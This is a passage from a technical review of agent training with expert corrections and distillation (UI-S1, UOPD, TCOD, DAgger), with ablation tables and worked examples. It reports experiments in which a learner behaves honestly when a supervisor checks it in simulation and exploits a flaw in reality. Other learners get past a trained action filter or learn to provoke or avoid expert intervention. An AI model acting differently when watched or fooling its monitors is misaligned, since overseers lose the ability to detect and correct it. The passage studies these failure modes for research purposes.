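Their main experiment offers the agent a simulated task or a real one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw earns one more point in each. If the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt, and the agent gets −3. Q-learning chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and kept getting caught. Sarsa with executed actions chose the simulated task, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves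 honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Each learner's result was the same in all 100 runs.

Q-learning ignores modifications only if it records the action that was executed. Langlois and Everitt point out that if it records its own proposal instead, the modification becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning adapts to it. This holds when the modification depends only on the agent's choice in the current state. A learner that credits a wrong proposal with the rewards after a patch can adapt to the patch in the same way, so UI-S1's cut-off rule removes the credit that would reward this adaptation.

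Expert corrections usually raise an agent's reward, unlike interruptions, which usually lower it, so a learner could come to seek corrections. Suppose that on a difficult turn the student's best attempt leads to success 40% of the time, while an obviously bad proposal prompts the expert to step in with an action that leads to success 90% of the time. If the reward depends only on final success and is credited to the student's proposal, the student learns to make the bad proposal. UI-S1's step reward discourages this because a bad proposal immediately loses up to 0.9 in reward.

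Students that only copy the expert's action at each history have no incentive to rely on later correction, because their training target doesn't depend on later events. The imitation method AggreVaTe is an exception because its cost-to-go assumes that the expert finishes the task, so it can favour actions that pay off only with the expert's help.

A learner might also fool the detector. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to get past a trained filter that screened its actions. UOPD's detector measures the teacher's confidence in the student's text, and UOPD trains the student to write text that raises that confidence. UOPD is therefore designed to teach the student to avoid intervention, which is useful only as long as the teacher is more confident in better actions.

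### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

Even without rewards, a model can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog (*Shaking the foundations*, 2021). An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's records learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Acting alone, the model doesn't know where the prize is and picks a box at random. But its choice appears in its history just as the expert's did, so it predicts the prize with certainty when the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

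They also simulated five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If the model treats its own play as the expert's choice, the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, rise sixfold, and the loss then cuts them to a third. Together, these changes double the odds, so the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33% after a loss. If the model learned only from the loss, the probability would fall to about 8%. In two of three sample runs, the model that treated its own plays as evidence mostly repeated the wrong machine, while the model that learned only from the results ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three.

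This delusion can arise only if the expert knows something that isn't in the student's history, and it weakens as observations reveal the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues expect little effect where observations are informative, as many phone screens may be.

The remedy resembles DAgger. The student acts, its action enters the history, and the expert then supplies the action it would have taken, which becomes the training target. From these histories, the student learns that its own earlier actions are little evidence of what the expert knows. The usual argument for DAgger is that it covers the states the student reaches, a benefit that shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the expert. But when the expert knows something the student can't observe, cloning stays biased regardless of the student's size or how much data it has.

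Recordings can't supply this training in general. Once the student departs from a recording, the rest of the recording no longer follows from the student's actions. Another recording that begins with the student's action may come from a task with a different hidden fact. A patch avoids this mismatch by replacing the student's action with the recorded one, but the history then contains an action chosen by someone who may have known more than the student.

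Mixed rollouts should fall in between, though this is an inference from the theory that Ortega and colleagues did not test. In the earlier example, only the expert knows which of four colleagues is the manager. Suppose the agent addresses the report on turn 1 and sends it on turn 2. If the expert takes turn 1 half of the time, the name in the training history is right in 62.5% of cases ($0.5+0.5\times0.25$). A student that can't tell who wrote the name learns to trust it at that rate, even though the student alone picks the right name only 25% of the time. If the expert stops taking turns by the end of training, the student learns the correct figure from the later rollouts.

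UI-S1's patches may partly avoid this problem by accident. A patched step lacks the reasoning that the student's own steps include, so the student could learn to treat the two differently.

### Executing the teacher's action and training on it

Ablations in *UOPD* separate the two things a correction does, which are changing the rollout and supplying a training target. In one version, the teacher's action runs but the student doesn't train on it. In another, the student trains on the teacher's action but its own action runs. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter student, working alone after training:

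| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | WebShop score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPD | 88.1 | 85.3 | 77.5 | 66.9 |
| Teacher's action runs, no training on it | 86.2 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 66.1 |
| Training on the teacher's action, student's action runs | 89.5 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 69.0 |
| Both | 90.0 | 88.8 | 82.4 | 69.3 |

Running the teacher's actions without training on them gave the lowest score in unfamiliar rooms, 4.5 points or about six tasks below OPD. This is consistent with reliance on the teacher, since the student had help on hard turns in training and did worse without it. A simpler explanation is that the student in this version gets no training signal on the turns where the teacher acts, which are the turns it found hardest. A run that let the student act on those same turns but dropped them from the loss would separate the two explanations.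 The score on WebShop rose by 2.2 points, so the harm wasn't general.

Comparing the last two rows gives more direct evidence about reliance. Both students trained on the teacher's actions, but only one had them executed. If executing corrections did more harm than good, that student should have done worse without the teacher. It did better by 4.8 points on WebShop's score and by 4.5 points in unfamiliar rooms, though the latter is a difference of six tasks and could partly be luck. It did about equally well on the other two measures. The two kinds of help seem to work together, since neither alone improved on OPD in unfamiliar rooms.

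The weight on the teacher's action also matters. With half the standard weight, the student scored 86.3 in unfamiliar rooms and 78.0 on WebShop. With double the weight, it scored 86.8 and 77.3. Both versions scored lower than the standard setting.

### Why imitation can help where reverse KL hurts

On corrected turns, UOPD trains the student to imitate the teacher's action and applies no loss to the student's rejected proposal. One justification is a proposition that a small reverse-KL update can lower the student's expected reward in cases where an imitation update raises it.

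The proof uses one decision with three actions, two of which succeed. The student chooses evenly among them. The teacher strongly prefers one of the successful actions and almost never takes the other. The following numbers satisfy the proposition's conditions, with a step size of 0.5 for both losses:

| Action | Result | Student | Teacher | After reverse KL step | After imitation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
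| A | Success | 33% | 79% | 44% | 41% |
| B | Success | 33% | 1% | 21% | 28% |
| C | Failure | 33% | 20% | 35% | 31% |
| Success rate | | 67% | 80% | 65% | 69% |

As in Agrawal and colleagues' counterexample, the reverse KL step sharply lowers the probability of the action that the student overuses most, here B, and shifts some of that probability to the action that fails. Imitation depends on the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities, so it makes C less likely because the student takes C more often than the teacher does.

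The proposition concerns a single small step and doesn't show how often agents meet such decisions. The ablations don't test it, because removing imitation left corrected turns with no training loss. A direct test would execute the teacher's action but apply reverse KL to the student's rejected proposal.

### Shortening the expert's opening

*TCOD* withdraws help in a different way. In its B2F version, the program replays the opening of a successful teacher trajectory, and the student finishes the task. The student trains only on its own turns. At first it takes just the last step, and its part grows by one step for every two training updates. With a 20-step trajectory, it does the whole task after 38 of the 250 updates. The F2B version has no teacher actions, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the teacher's openings add or cost. The table shows success on ALFWorld:

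| Training | 3B, familiar rooms | 3B, unfamiliar rooms | 7B, familiar rooms | 7B, unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPD | 65.7 | 60.5 | 75.4 | 72.1 |
| Teacher's opening (B2F) | 77.9 | 70.9 | 86.4 | 77.6 |
| Short rollouts (F2B) | 81.4 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 76.1 |

The smaller student did better without the teacher's openings, by about 11 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and the larger one did slightly better with them. The first result would fit a weaker student that came to depend on good openings. But another weak student, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 18.6% over three benchmarks with either version. (OPD left that student at 0.2%, although Li, Zheng and colleagues got 16.1% from OPD with a student of the same size on the same benchmarks, so the collapse isn't inevitable.)

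The 7-billion-parameter B2F student also solved 20.7% of 121 tasks that the teacher had failed in all ten attempts. The method needs a successful teacher trajectory, so the student had probably never practised these tasks from a teacher's opening steps and can't have depended on them there.

The training curves look more like reliance, but the evidence is mixed. The 7B student's success in training rollouts started high, dropped as the teacher's openings got shorter, and then recovered. That drop isn't evidence of reliance, because success inevitably falls when the student has to do more of each task. Success on the familiar-room test also dropped partway through training, which is more informative because the student did each test task from its beginning. But success in unfamiliar rooms and on the hard tasks stayed fairly stable, which is evidence against a general loss of independence.

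*TCOD* interprets the dip as a temporary effect of harder training. Its main text says end-to-end success rises steadily, which doesn't match the dip in its appendix. In a rerun in *UOPD*, a 3B student's performance also dropped as the openings shortened, and *UOPD* suggests that starting from the teacher's states may not prepare a student for longer sequences of its own. That student finished within two points of OPD in both kinds of room, so any reliance barely showed in the final scores.

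### Testing for reliance directly

Lu and colleagues, *TCOD* and *UOPD* all measure how well a student performs alone after different kinds of training. Dependence on correction is one possible explanation for the differences, but none of these studies tests it directly. The same is true of Li, Zheng and colleagues' results with fixed shares of teacher turns.

A drop in success when the expert leaves isn't enough to show reliance, because any student, even an untrained one, does worse without useful corrections. A better test would track the student's proposals before the expert replaces them. Two students could train on the same histories and expert targets, but only one would have later rewards credited to its rejected proposals. Both would then propose actions for the same set of new histories, without the expert. If unearned credit causes reliance, the student that received it should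 make more mistakes, especially the kinds the expert used to correct.

The self-delusion account needs a different test, because the proposed problem is how the student reads its history. A developer could give trained students histories that contain an unsupported guess, such as a report addressed to a colleague whose name nobody has looked up, and count how often they check the name before sending. If the account is right, students that trained with a better-informed expert taking half of the turns should check less often than students that took every turn themselves.
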